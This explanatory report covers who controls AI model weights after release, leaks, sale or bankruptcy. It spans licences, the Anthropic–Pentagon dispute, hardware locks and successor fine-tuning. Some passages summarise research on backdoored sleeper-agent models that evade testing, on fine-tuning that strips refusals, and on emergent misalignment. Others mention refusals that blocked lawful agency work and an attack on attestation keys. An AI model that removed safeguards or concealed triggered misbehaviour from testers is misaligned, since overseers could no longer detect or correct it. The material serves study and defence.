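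Suppose a company publishes a model under Apache 2.0 in January and deletes it in March. Someone who downloaded it in February gives a copy to a friend in April. Both may keep using it, because Apache 2.0 grants a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" permission to anyone who receives the files and follows the terms. The company can publish its next version under stricter terms, but it can't apply them to the old one.

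The licence for Stable Diffusion grants irrevocable permission to copy, change and share the model, although it prohibits certain harmful uses. It calls for users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version, and the licensor reserves the right to restrict use that breaks the terms, remotely if possible. The published weights contain no mechanism for restricting use, and anyone who keeps using an old version is unlikely to be contacted about it.

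This licence lets people share modified versions of a model, but it doesn't clearly give the public a right to a version that its maker has never released. A commenter in the Hugging Face discussion therefore went too far in arguing that nobody could steal version 1.5 because its makers had built it by further training earlier versions under this licence. The publisher also needs the authority to grant the licence. If Stability had been the only owner of version 1.5, a licence from Runway would have given users no rights to it, even if the licence said it was irrevocable.

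Meta can terminate a user's Llama 3 licence if the user breaks its terms, and the user must then delete the model, according to ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement*. Meta can't use this clause merely because it regrets the release. The MIT licence doesn't mention revocation, and lawyers disagree about whether an owner could withdraw such a licence from someone who paid nothing for it. A company that had relied on the licence to build a product would have a strong objection.

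Legal threats work best against people who want to obey the law. AI-RADAR's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* reports that in 2026 Heretic, a free software project, removed its modified Llama models from every repository it controlled after receiving a notice from Meta. Users who already had the models kept their copies.

### How a rewrite differs from a copy

Copyright protects the way a programmer wrote a program, but others may write their own program that does the same thing. A company can do this with a "clean room". One team studies the original and writes a description of what it does. A second team, which has never seen the original, writes new code from the description. If parts of the two programs look alike, the second team can show that it didn't copy them.

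Within hours of the Claude Code leak, a Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, used OpenAI's programming assistant Codex to rebuild its core in another language, Python. The result, Claw-Code, soon had about 100,000 bookmarks on GitHub, and Jenkins describes it as the fastest-growing project in the site's history. Anthropic's notice covered only direct copies, and Claw-Code was still online at the end of April.

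Claw-Code's legal position is uncertain. Its makers say that independent audits found none of Anthropic's code in it. But translating a novel requires the author's permission, and translating a program can require it too. Jenkins thinks Claw-Code is probably a derivative work, meaning an adaptation of the original. Jin's process also lacked the separation of a clean room, because the rewrite drew on the leaked code, and telling an AI assistant to write everything "from scratch" doesn't remove what it has just read.

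American courts have sometimes allowed copying code to build compatible products. In *Google v. Oracle*, the Supreme Court let Google reuse about 11,500 lines of code that programmers needed to apply skills they already had. A rewrite that offers the same service as Claude Code, and could draw subscribers away from Anthropic, is harder to defend on that ground.

Anthropic's copyright claim may be weak because Claude reportedly wrote about 90 percent of Claude Code, and code without enough human authorship may have no copyright. Anthropic would have to show which parts its engineers wrote, or how closely they directed the rest. A lawsuit against Claw-Code could end with a ruling that much of the original Claude Code is free to copy, which gives Anthropic a reason not to sue.

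heise online's *Claude Code Leak* argues that companies can probably no longer protect their intellectual property by keeping source code secret. The case supports a narrower conclusion. Jin could rebuild the program overnight because the code was public, so secrecy had been worth something until the day of the leak. What has changed is the time available for a recall. A competent team might once have needed months to rewrite such a program, and a company that removed most copies in the first week would have kept much of its lead.

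Weights can't be rewritten in this way, because nobody can read them as instructions and express the same ideas in other words. The nearest equivalent is distillation, which means training a new model on the original's answers. Distillation takes more computing power than rewriting a program, but it is easier with a leaked model because the developer can no longer limit or monitor the questions people ask the model.

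### Whether people should want recalls to work

The two senators argued that a company that runs a model itself can update it when people abuse it, but a released model like LLaMA "will always be available to bad actors". If 1,000 people have downloaded a dangerous model and 990 delete it, any of the other ten can still use it and publish it again.

How much a partial recall helps depends on the harm. If a model could help one skilled person do great damage, even a single remaining copy is dangerous. A partial recall can still reduce misuse that depends on large numbers of casual users, such as making fake sexual images of classmates, because many of those users will take whatever the main websites offer and won't look for a torrent.

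Testing a model before publishing it may only delay publication by a week, whereas a developer that publishes first can't reverse the decision if the test goes badly. This favours testing before release, and perhaps offering the model through an API for a few months first. It doesn't show that developers should never publish. The senators who wrote to Meta about the LLaMA leak accepted that open access lets more people find and fix a model's faults, and that concentrating AI in a few companies could harm competition. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, regarded their letter as intimidation. In the institute's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, he suggests that officials distrust open software because it is harder to control, and that companies selling closed products would like a competitor to disappear.

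Failed recalls protect people who depend on a published model. A researcher who tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2023 needs the same weights to repeat the experiment, and a small company may have built its product on them. If Runway's deletion had removed every copy, both would have lost the model for reasons they couldn't influence. A fully effective recall would let an owner withdraw a model because of a safety problem, but also because of a takeover, a quarrel with a partner or a wish to sell something newer.

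People who keep a withdrawn model take on a risk, since nobody has to tell them about its faults or send them repairs. They may also get a version that a stranger has altered. Even after a developer has given up on removing the copies, it can reduce both risks by publicly describing the fault and listing the hashes of the affected files. Users could then check whether they have the faulty version, and websites could attach a warning to it.

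## What happens when a model runs on another organisation's machines or is sold

A developer can plan better for copies it hands over under a contract than for copies that escape. A customer that installs a model on its own machines, or a company that buys one, can agree with the developer in advance on who may run, change and stop it. In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense went to court over how much control a developer keeps after installation.

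### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Since March 2025 the U.S. Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The terms of use prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the department asked for a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that today's models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance violates fundamental rights.

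On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk. He made the designation formal on 3 March, under two laws. Newsday reports that the Pentagon also cancelled a $200 million contract with Anthropic and later made a deal with OpenAI.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, set out the government's written case in a four-page memo. He warned that the company could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations. On 17 March he told the California court that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to do one or the other.

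Thiyagu Ramasamy, who heads Anthropic's public sector business, denied this in a sworn declaration. He wrote that Anthropic has no back door or remote "kill switch", and that its staff can't log into a military system to change or disable a model. AI News (2026), which repeats a report by WIRED, adds that Anthropic could supply updates only with the approval of the government and its cloud provider, Amazon Web Services. Ramasamy also said that Anthropic can't see what military users type.

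The government offered no evidence against this account. A week after his first declaration, Michael filed a second one that discussed only the risk in new versions of the model. By the summer, government lawyers were telling the court that live access to a deployed model was not the department's "true concern".

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law at issue defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin found no reason to suspect Anthropic of planning sabotage, and concluded that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it.

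On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions".

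The majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Judge Lin's order describes what appears to be the same incident. The ordinary commercial model refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. This is weak evidence of a danger to military operations, but it does show that refusals trained into a model can interfere with lawful government work.

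Neither ruling depends on Anthropic being able to reach an installed copy of the model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that by the appeal, the government no longer claimed Anthropic could do this. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply altered updates.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Such requests usually fail, but Morse expects this one to succeed because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case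 Next?*, 2026). For now, the department can keep removing Claude and forbid contractors to use it on department work. The ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

### The running copy, the next version and the terms

The two sides were often arguing about different powers. The department and its cloud provider control the running copy of Claude Gov. Its files don't change by themselves, so the copy will keep answering the same way even if Anthropic objects to how the department uses it.

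Anthropic decides which new versions to train and whether to offer them, but cloud providers and the department decide whether to approve them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a Claude model can't be patched like ordinary software, so each new version is a complete replacement. Before approving a new version, the providers and the department test it with prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.

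Testing protects the department better against a model that refuses common tasks than against one that misbehaves only in rare circumstances. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have missed it. The government's worry about "poisoned" updates is therefore technically sound, but it applies to any supplier of a large model. Judge Lin made the same point about suppliers of military software in general.

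The terms of use are Anthropic's weakest control. Her order calls them "a purely contractual limit", since Anthropic can neither enforce them technically nor see how the department uses the model. Michael complained that Anthropic wanted the department to phone for permission before making an exception to one of its two restrictions. Even if the department had agreed, the software would not have made it wait for an answer. If Anthropic learned of a breach, it could sue, end the contract or withhold the next version, but the installed copy would keep working.

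Anthropic has much more power over models it serves from machines it controls, such as Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it disabled for all customers in June 2026. Just after 5 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing export controls on both models. The rules covered foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, and the company had no effective way to check its users' nationality, according to Fortune (2026). Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

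### How a developer could lock a copy it has handed over

A developer that wants more protection than a contract provides can try to ensure that the customer, such as a bank, never holds a readable copy of the model. The developer sends encrypted files, which the customer's machines can decrypt only under conditions the developer sets.

The developer first encrypts the weights and keeps the key. This works only if the bank has never had an unencrypted copy. If engineers left one on a test server during an earlier trial, the bank can use that copy without the key. The developer must also protect the key on its own systems.

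Next, the bank's processor uses confidential computing to load the approved inference program into a protected area of memory. A large model runs on several AI chips at once, so the chips and the connections between them need the same protection. A flaw in any of these parts can expose the weights.

The developer then needs proof of what is running. In a process called attestation, the processor calculates a hash of the program in the protected area and signs it with a private key that belongs to that chip. The signed report includes a random number the developer has just sent, so the bank can't submit an old report. The developer checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the hash with its list of approved programs. This assumes that the chip maker is honest and that nobody has extracted the chip's private key. Attestation also proves only which program is running,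 so it will still succeed if the approved program has a bug that leaks weights.

If the report is valid, the developer's server sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected area can open. The program then decrypts the weights and starts answering questions. The developer can build its filters into the same program, and the bank can't remove them without changing the hash and losing the key at the next check. Anthropic's terms for Claude Gov were not backed by technical controls of this kind.

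The key expires on a set date. The program must request a new key before then, and if none arrives, it wipes the weights from memory. The developer has to trust the program to do this, which is one reason to check its hash. The program also needs a clock that the bank can't alter. The developer can revoke the bank's access by refusing the next request.

A key's lifetime determines how quickly revocation takes effect and how long the bank can run the model without a connection. Suppose keys last seven days and the program renews them daily. If the developer revokes access just after a renewal, the model keeps running for up to seven days. If the bank's connection fails just before a renewal, the bank has six days to repair it. With one-hour keys, revocation would stop misuse within an hour, but an hour without a connection would also stop the bank's service.

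The customer is the hardest attacker to stop because it has the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. With physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment, they extracted secrets from protected areas on current Intel and AMD server processors, including keys used for attestation. Someone with such a key can make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one, and the developer's server will then send it the decryption key. The attack only has to succeed once, because a decrypted copy of the model needs no renewal. Chip makers generally don't promise to stop attacks by people who can open the machine.

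A bank is unlikely to attack its own servers because it would risk its contract and reputation, but a hostile state that seizes a data centre has no such reason to hold back. The lock therefore works best against a customer's careless or dishonest employees, and against thieves who get only the disks. It doesn't prevent distillation, because the bank still receives the model's answers.

Since 2025 Google has offered its Gemini models on customers' own premises, including sites with no outside connection, using Nvidia chips with confidential computing. Nvidia says this protects both the customer's prompts and Google's model. Google can't refuse a renewal over the network at a disconnected site, so any cut-off would have to come from an expiry date set in advance or take effect when someone brings in new files. Several cloud companies also rent out machines with protected processors and attestation,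 mainly so that customers can hide their data from the cloud company. The same hardware could enforce a developer's conditions, but renting it doesn't by itself give a developer that power.

### The same lock can stop misuse and cut off a customer

A developer that can stop misuse by withholding the keys a model needs to run can also use them to cut off a customer for other reasons. It could refuse a key because the customer is building a weapon, but also because a payment is late or the chief executive is annoyed with the customer. A ship out of contact for two weeks would lose the use of a model whose keys expire after seven days, even if the developer had not refused to renew them.

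If Claude Gov had used such a lock, the government's first accusation would have been correct, because Anthropic could have shut the model down during an operation by refusing to renew the key. The lock would also have let Anthropic enforce its two restrictions, but only crudely, since it would still have needed to learn about a breach and could only have stopped every use at once. Because Anthropic gave up that power, it could truthfully tell the court that it couldn't interfere.

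In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in the Washington case, objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". An army can reasonably worry about this when choosing a supplier, but it is a weaker argument for punishing a supplier that had announced its restrictions openly and could not technically enforce them.

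Ordinary customers can also lose access to a model at short notice. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the programming tool company Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Windsurf's chief executive said he had less than five days' notice. Nobody had accused Windsurf of misuse, but Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for his company to be selling Claude to OpenAI.

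The appeals court's ruling may discourage developers from building locks for government customers. The National Law Review points out that, on the majority's reading, a company could be a supply chain risk if it can switch off its software when a customer doesn't pay, or if it can send out updates. A developer that adds remote revocation to prevent misuse would fit both descriptions.

A contract can reduce the conflict. The developer could issue the customer a 90-day key that the developer cannot shorten, and promise to renew it unless a court or an agreed arbitrator finds misuse. The customer would then have up to three months to move to another supplier, but a customer that was abusing the model could also continue for that long. In the Pentagon case, both sides wanted a transition period. Hegseth ordered Anthropic to continue its services for up to six months, and Anthropic had already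 offered to help the department switch to another provider without disrupting its operations.

### Selling the model, or licensing it and hiring the team

Contracts can also transfer a model permanently to a new owner. In the simplest case, a buyer purchases all of the company's shares. The company still owns the same files and owes the same duties, and only its shareholders change. Other kinds of sale separate the files from the duties.

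| | Asset sale | Licence and hire | Sale in insolvency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Buyer, if the contract lists them | Both companies | Winning bidder, subject to existing licences |
| Training data | Buyer, where the seller may pass it on | First company, unless the licence includes it | Buyer, within privacy promises and court conditions |
| Code | Buyer, if listed | Both, as far as the licence goes | Winning bidder |
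| Know-how | Staff who accept the buyer's offer | Mostly the company that hires | Often lost, because staff have left |
| Customer contracts | Those the buyer takes over | First company | Those the buyer picks; other customers claim money |

In an asset sale, the buyer gets only what the contract lists. In February 2025, HP agreed to pay $116 million for parts of Humane, a start-up that made a wearable AI assistant called the AI Pin. HP took the software platform, more than 300 patents and patent applications, and many of the staff, but not the device business. Ten days after the announcement, the pins lost their connection to Humane's servers and most of their functions stopped working. No one in the deal had promised customers that the service would continue.

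An incomplete list can also hurt the buyer. "All software" may not clearly include weights, and "the model" may not include earlier checkpoints. Data is harder still, because the seller may hold it under a licence that forbids transfer. (Some legal duties attach to the new owner even if the contract doesn't mention them.)

In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company pays for permission to use a start-up's technology and hires most of the people who built it. In March 2024 Microsoft did this with Inflection AI, the developer of the chatbot Pi. Press reports put the price at about $650 million. Microsoft got a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models and hired two founders and most of the roughly 70 employees. Inflection kept its models and continued as a smaller business serving companies. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority later decided that the hiring and the licence together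 amounted to a merger, and cleared it.

Such a deal leaves two companies with the right to run the same model. The start-up still owns the weights and has to serve its existing customers, but most of the people who could repair a fault now work for the larger company, which usually has no duty to those customers.

Windsurf was split even further in July 2025. After OpenAI's planned purchase fell through, Google paid about $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to some of Windsurf's technology and hired its chief executive and part of the research team. Days later the start-up Cognition bought the rest of the company, including its intellectual property and brand, and took on the remaining staff. Cognition became the owner but couldn't stop Google from using the technology it had licensed.

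### What happens to a model in a bankruptcy

A bankrupt company's creditors want its assets sold for as much as possible, and private weights may be among the most valuable. In the United States, a court-appointed trustee can sell them, or the existing managers can under the court's supervision, and the buyer usually doesn't take on the company's old debts. A lender that took the intellectual property as security has a claim to the proceeds before ordinary creditors. Until the sale, whoever is running the company has to find the cloud account that holds the weights and keep paying for it, or they may be deleted.

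No American bankruptcy court appears to have applied these rules to the sale of a large language model yet. The closest prominent case concerned the genetic data of about 15 million customers of 23andMe, a genetic testing company that filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. A non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki bought the business for $305 million that July and promised to keep honouring the privacy policy, including the right to delete data. Several states had objected to selling the data without customers' consent. A buyer of a bankrupt AI company's training data could face the same objection.

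The owner's bankruptcy can also affect customers with a licence to the model, because a trustee may "reject" a contract, which means refusing to perform it any further. In *Lubrizol v. Richmond Metal Finishers*, a 1985 case about a metal-coating process, an appeals court held that a licensee lost the right to use the technology when the bankrupt owner rejected the licence. The licensee could only claim money, like any other creditor. Congress responded in 1988 with section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code.

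Section 365(n) lets the licensee either treat the licence as ended and claim damages, or keep using the intellectual property as it stood when the bankruptcy began, for the rest of the licence, as long as it keeps paying royalties. If the contract entitles the licensee to a copy, the trustee must hand over any copy it holds, and can't stop anyone else who has a copy from handing it over. The trustee doesn't have to provide repairs, support or new versions.

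The insolvency administrator of the German chip maker Qimonda tried to end patent licences held by Samsung and others, as German law allowed. An American appeals court ruled in 2013 that section 365(n) still protected the licensees' rights to Qimonda's US patents. Licensees under other countries' laws can't count on similar treatment.

The section's definition of intellectual property includes trade secrets, so it probably covers private weights. A customer that only sends requests through an API is in a much weaker position, because it has bought a service and has no copy to keep. A customer with an encrypted copy falls in between. Suppose a hospital has three years left on its licence, but its copy needs a new key every week from the bankrupt developer's server. The hospital may keep its legal right to use the model, but the trustee could argue that running the server is a service it no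 longer has to perform. If the court agreed, the hospital would be unable to open its copy even though its licence was still valid.

### What escrow adds

With escrow, the developer deposits a copy of the model with an independent company, which releases it to the customer under specified conditions. Software customers have used escrow for decades to get source code when a supplier fails. For a model, the deposit has to include the weights, tokenizer, inference code, instructions and any key needed to decrypt them. The developer must update the deposit with each new version, or the customer may receive an outdated model.

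A clause that releases the files to the customer when the supplier goes bankrupt may be unenforceable in the United States, because bankruptcy law there generally overrides clauses that end or change a contract merely for that reason. A safer condition is a failure the customer can prove, such as 30 days without the promised support. The contract should also give the customer a right to use the released files, because holding a copy doesn't create a licence.

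Few customers test an escrow deposit before they need it. The escrow company can check that the files open, but a better test is to install the model on an empty machine and ask it some questions. Escrow companies offer to hold AI models, but these contracts are normally private, and there seems to be no public case of a large model's weights being released because its developer failed. Escrow also creates another copy that could be stolen, held by a company whose security the developer doesn't control.

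### A worked handover

Suppose a hospital software company buys a medical model with 70 billion weights from a start-up, in an asset sale that closes on 1 March. Four hospitals run encrypted copies of the model on their own machines, using keys from the start-up's server that last seven days. The buyer holds back a tenth of the price until it has completed the tests in the table.

| What the buyer needs | What goes wrong without it | Test |
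|---|---|---|
| Final weights and the last full checkpoint | It can't run the model, or can't resume training where it stopped | Compare hashes, then load both |
| Tokenizer, architecture and inference code | The weights are useless | Start the model on an empty machine |
| System prompt, filters and safety tests | The product behaves differently | Repeat the seller's tests and compare scores |
| Training code, data and data licences | It can't retrain the model or show where the data came from | Repeat a short part of the training |
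| Signing keys and the key server | Hospitals reject its updates, and their copies stop | Send one small update and one renewal to each hospital |
| Cloud, code and domain accounts | The seller can still change or delete things | Confirm that the seller's logins fail |
| Two or three engineers for a few months | Nobody knows why the settings are as they are | Have the buyer's staff do a release while they watch |

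Moving the files is the quickest part of the transfer. The full checkpoint of 980 gigabytes takes about two hours and ten minutes over a 1-gigabit connection, and 20 terabytes of training data take just under two days. The buyer's copy may not give exactly the same answers as the seller's, because different hardware can round numbers slightly differently. It is fairer to compare the two copies by their scores on several hundred medical questions.

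Replacing the key server requires the most careful timing. If the start-up turns its server off on 1 March, all four hospitals will lose the model by 8 March. The buyer should start its own server first, and the start-up should shut down the old one only after every hospital has renewed a key from the new one. The buyer then encrypts the next version of the model under a key that the start-up has never had. This protects future versions, but the start-up could still open any old files it has kept.

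The seller lists 12 other copies of the weights. Three are in the start-up's own cloud storage, and the start-up deletes them at closing. Two are backups that expire after 90 days, on 30 May. An outside evaluator has one and deletes it on request. The other six will last longer. The four hospitals have four of them, an escrow company has one, and the start-up's lawyers must preserve one for a lawsuit. The buyer can take over the contracts for the hospital and escrow copies. It can ask the start-up to encrypt the lawsuit copy, leave it with outside lawyers and delete it when the case ends.

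A copy of the model that an engineer took home two years ago won't be on the list of copies. The buyer can ask the start-up to state under oath that it has searched for others, and to pay compensation if one turns up, but a start-up that closes after the sale may have no money left. The founders can also make the same promise personally, and the last part of the price can stay in a third party's account for a year.

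The contract also has to cover models made from the one being sold. If the start-up trained a smaller model on the larger one's answers, a search for copies won't find the smaller model. Unless the contract includes that model, the start-up may be free to keep selling it to the buyer's competitors.

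## What a successor team can change in a model

The hospital software company in the handover example now owns a medical model and can change how it behaves. Anyone else with a working copy can do the same. Most changes cost far less than the original training, and several can weaken a model's safety training even when the team doesn't intend it.

### Six kinds of change

| Change | What the team needs | What it gets |
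|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | A text editor | The same weights with different instructions |
| Fine-tuning | Example answers and enough memory to train every weight | A complete new set of weights |
| Low-rank adaptation | The same examples and much less memory | A small add-on file |
| Merging | Two or more models with the same architecture | New weights without any training |
| Compression | The weights and sometimes a little sample text | A smaller model that is cheaper to run |
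| Continued training | Billions of tokens of text and many processors | A model with new knowledge |

A team can undo a new system prompt by restoring the old text, but fine-tuning changes the model itself. The team supplies examples of the answers it wants, and the training software adjusts the weights to make such answers more likely. With the Adam optimizer, this takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, made up of the 14 bytes in a full checkpoint and two for the correction the software calculates at each step. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 1,120 gigabytes, or 14 processors with 80 gigabytes each, not counting memory for the training text.

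Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this cost by leaving the original weights alone. A language model stores most of its weights in large grids of numbers called matrices. For a matrix W, the team trains two much thinner matrices, B and A, and then uses

W' = W + BA.

Suppose the weight matrix W has 4096 rows and 4096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B has 4096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4096 columns. Together they contain 2 × 4096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, 0.8 percent as many as W. B starts as all zeros, so the model is unchanged when training begins. The product BA has the same dimensions as W but can change it in only 16 independent directions, which is enough for many tasks. If the team adapts 128 such matrices, the add-on is about 34 megabytes at two bytes per number. The team can distribute that file separately or add BA to W permanently, which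 leaves no separate file to show that anyone adapted the model.

Merging averages the weights of two models. If a weight is 0.30 in one and 0.10 in the other, an equal merge sets it to 0.20. This works best when both models are fine-tuned versions of the same original, because their weights still correspond. The merged model may have the skills and faults of both. Casper and colleagues list merging among the changes that can impair a model's safety, along with quantization and pruning (compressing a model by removing the weights or components that seem to matter least).

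Continued training teaches a model new material, such as a language or a body of medical research. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text. Training a 70-billion-weight model on 10 billion more tokens then takes 4.2 × 10²¹ operations. A processor that manages 400 trillion operations a second would need about 2,900 hours, which costs roughly $7,300 at an illustrative $2.50 an hour. That is about a ten-thousandth of the reported cost of training GPT-4. (The amount of computing also helps to decide whether the team takes on legal duties for the result.)

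### How much safety training survives

Safety training often teaches a model to decline requests that it could still answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, cites evidence that this training acts as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain in place. Further training can remove the wrapper without teaching the model anything new. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

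Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent test, *TamperBench*. They modified 21 open-weight models, most with up to 8 billion weights, in nine ways each. For each pairing of model and method, they tried 40 settings and kept the one that made the model most willing to help with harmful requests. They excluded any setting that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by more than 10 percent. A separate AI system graded each answer from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

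Every model reached at least 0.74 under its most effective attack, and ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. LoRA, which takes less compute, did about as much damage as training every weight on harmful examples, averaging 0.81 compared with 0.82. In a smaller trial, LoRA training on 64 examples brought the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 to 0.93, so larger models don't seem to be safer in this respect.

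Without the limit on how much ability a model could lose, one model became very compliant, but its MMLU-Pro score fell from 59 to 18 percent, and its answers would be of little use to a criminal. Even with the limit, a convincing answer may be wrong, so the compliance scores measure willingness to help better than danger.

A team can also lose the safeguards by accident. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless examples made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Hossain and colleagues found the same with their harmless data, though the effect was much smaller than with harmful data. For the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 chat model, the average score was 0.35 after training on harmless data and 0.85 after training on harmful data. Both figures come from a search for the worst settings, so a company that fine-tunes its model once with sensible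 settings may do less damage.

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, substantially weakened refusals in two models from Google and Meta. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same effect in models that accept speech. The modified models could still detect that a request was harmful but no longer declined it.

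Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several explanations, including that safety training affects mainly the first few words of an answer, or only a small part of the network. Other explanations are that a few unusual training examples or overly aggressive settings cause the problem. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) proposes instead that fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism that steers harmful requests towards a refusal. On this account the mechanism is recoverable, which would also explain why safety can be restored.

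A successor may weaken refusals while fixing a real problem. A medical model might refuse to discuss a lethal dose with a doctor who is treating an overdose, and a hospital software company that took over the model would have good reason to change that. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) studies when teaching a model to answer harmless requests it used to refuse also makes it comply with harmful ones.

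Filtering the training data for harmful content won't catch this, because the data contains none. The company has to repeat the original safety tests after each change and compare the scores. It can also use training methods designed to protect refusals, such as RefusalGuard, which has had some success. Once the company has its own copy of the model, the original developer can't make it do either.

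### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

A model can also pick up bad behaviour unrelated to the task it is fine-tuned on. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. When they then asked it questions unrelated to programming, the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes, although the examples contained neither. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

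*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6 percent of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The second figure better indicates how widespread the behaviour was. Open-weight models trained in the same way showed a weaker effect.

As a control, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned another copy on the same insecure code, but with requests that presented it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment was largely absent in this copy. The code alone therefore can't explain the misalignment, and the model seems to have learned from the apparent intention behind the code.

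Emergent misalignment is different from a loss of refusals. Betley and colleagues found that their insecure-code model refused many more harmful requests than a model trained to comply with them. A successor that tests only refusals could therefore miss emergent misalignment. The researchers also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when a request contained a particular trigger, and its wider misbehaviour appeared only with that trigger too.

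The 2026 study of personas found the same pattern of internal activity behind the misbehaviour that training in four unrelated domains produced. The pattern already existed before fine-tuning. Blocking it throughout the training reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, and adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the share to as much as 45.4 percent. Narrow training may therefore strengthen a character that the model had already learned to imitate.

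Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that training a model on a narrow task can worsen its answers to a broad range of other questions, though unevenly. They used the model's internal activity before this training to partly predict which questions it would answer worse afterwards, which could help a successor team find problems early. They also tried different training schedules, but none preserved performance on the narrow task while clearly improving behaviour elsewhere.

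*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open-weight models with thirteen training datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately. Two models with the same overall rate of misbehaviour could misbehave in entirely different ways. The benchmark also compares each model with a version trained on matching harmless data, and tries to exclude answers that are bad only because training damaged the model's general ability. Earlier studies without these controls may have counted some such answers as misalignment.

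Rare faults are easy to miss in a short test. If a model gives a misaligned answer 1 percent of the time, a team that checks 50 independent answers has a 61 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. With 300 answers, the chance falls to 5 percent. The rate of misaligned answers varies between questions, so a team that tests only the product's normal use can miss the fault even with 300 answers.

### R1-1776: a successor that reversed the maker's choice

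In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons in steps before answering. R1 responded to many political questions about China with a refusal or a stock answer that repeated the government's position. DeepSeek had trained this behaviour into the weights, so it persisted when people ran the model on their own machines.

Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine, removed Chinese censorship from R1, as the model's permissive licence allowed. According to Artificial Analysis' *R1 1776*, it released the modified version on 18 February 2025, with the same number of weights, 671 billion. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and trained the model further with 40,000 prompts about them.

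On the Hugging Face page for R1 1776, Perplexity describes the model's answers as "unbiased, accurate, and factual". Perplexity tested the model on more than 1,000 sensitive questions, using human and AI judges, and reported that its mathematics and reasoning were as good as R1's. But the judges measured how often the model avoided a question or gave a sanitised answer, so a frank but false answer could pass the test.

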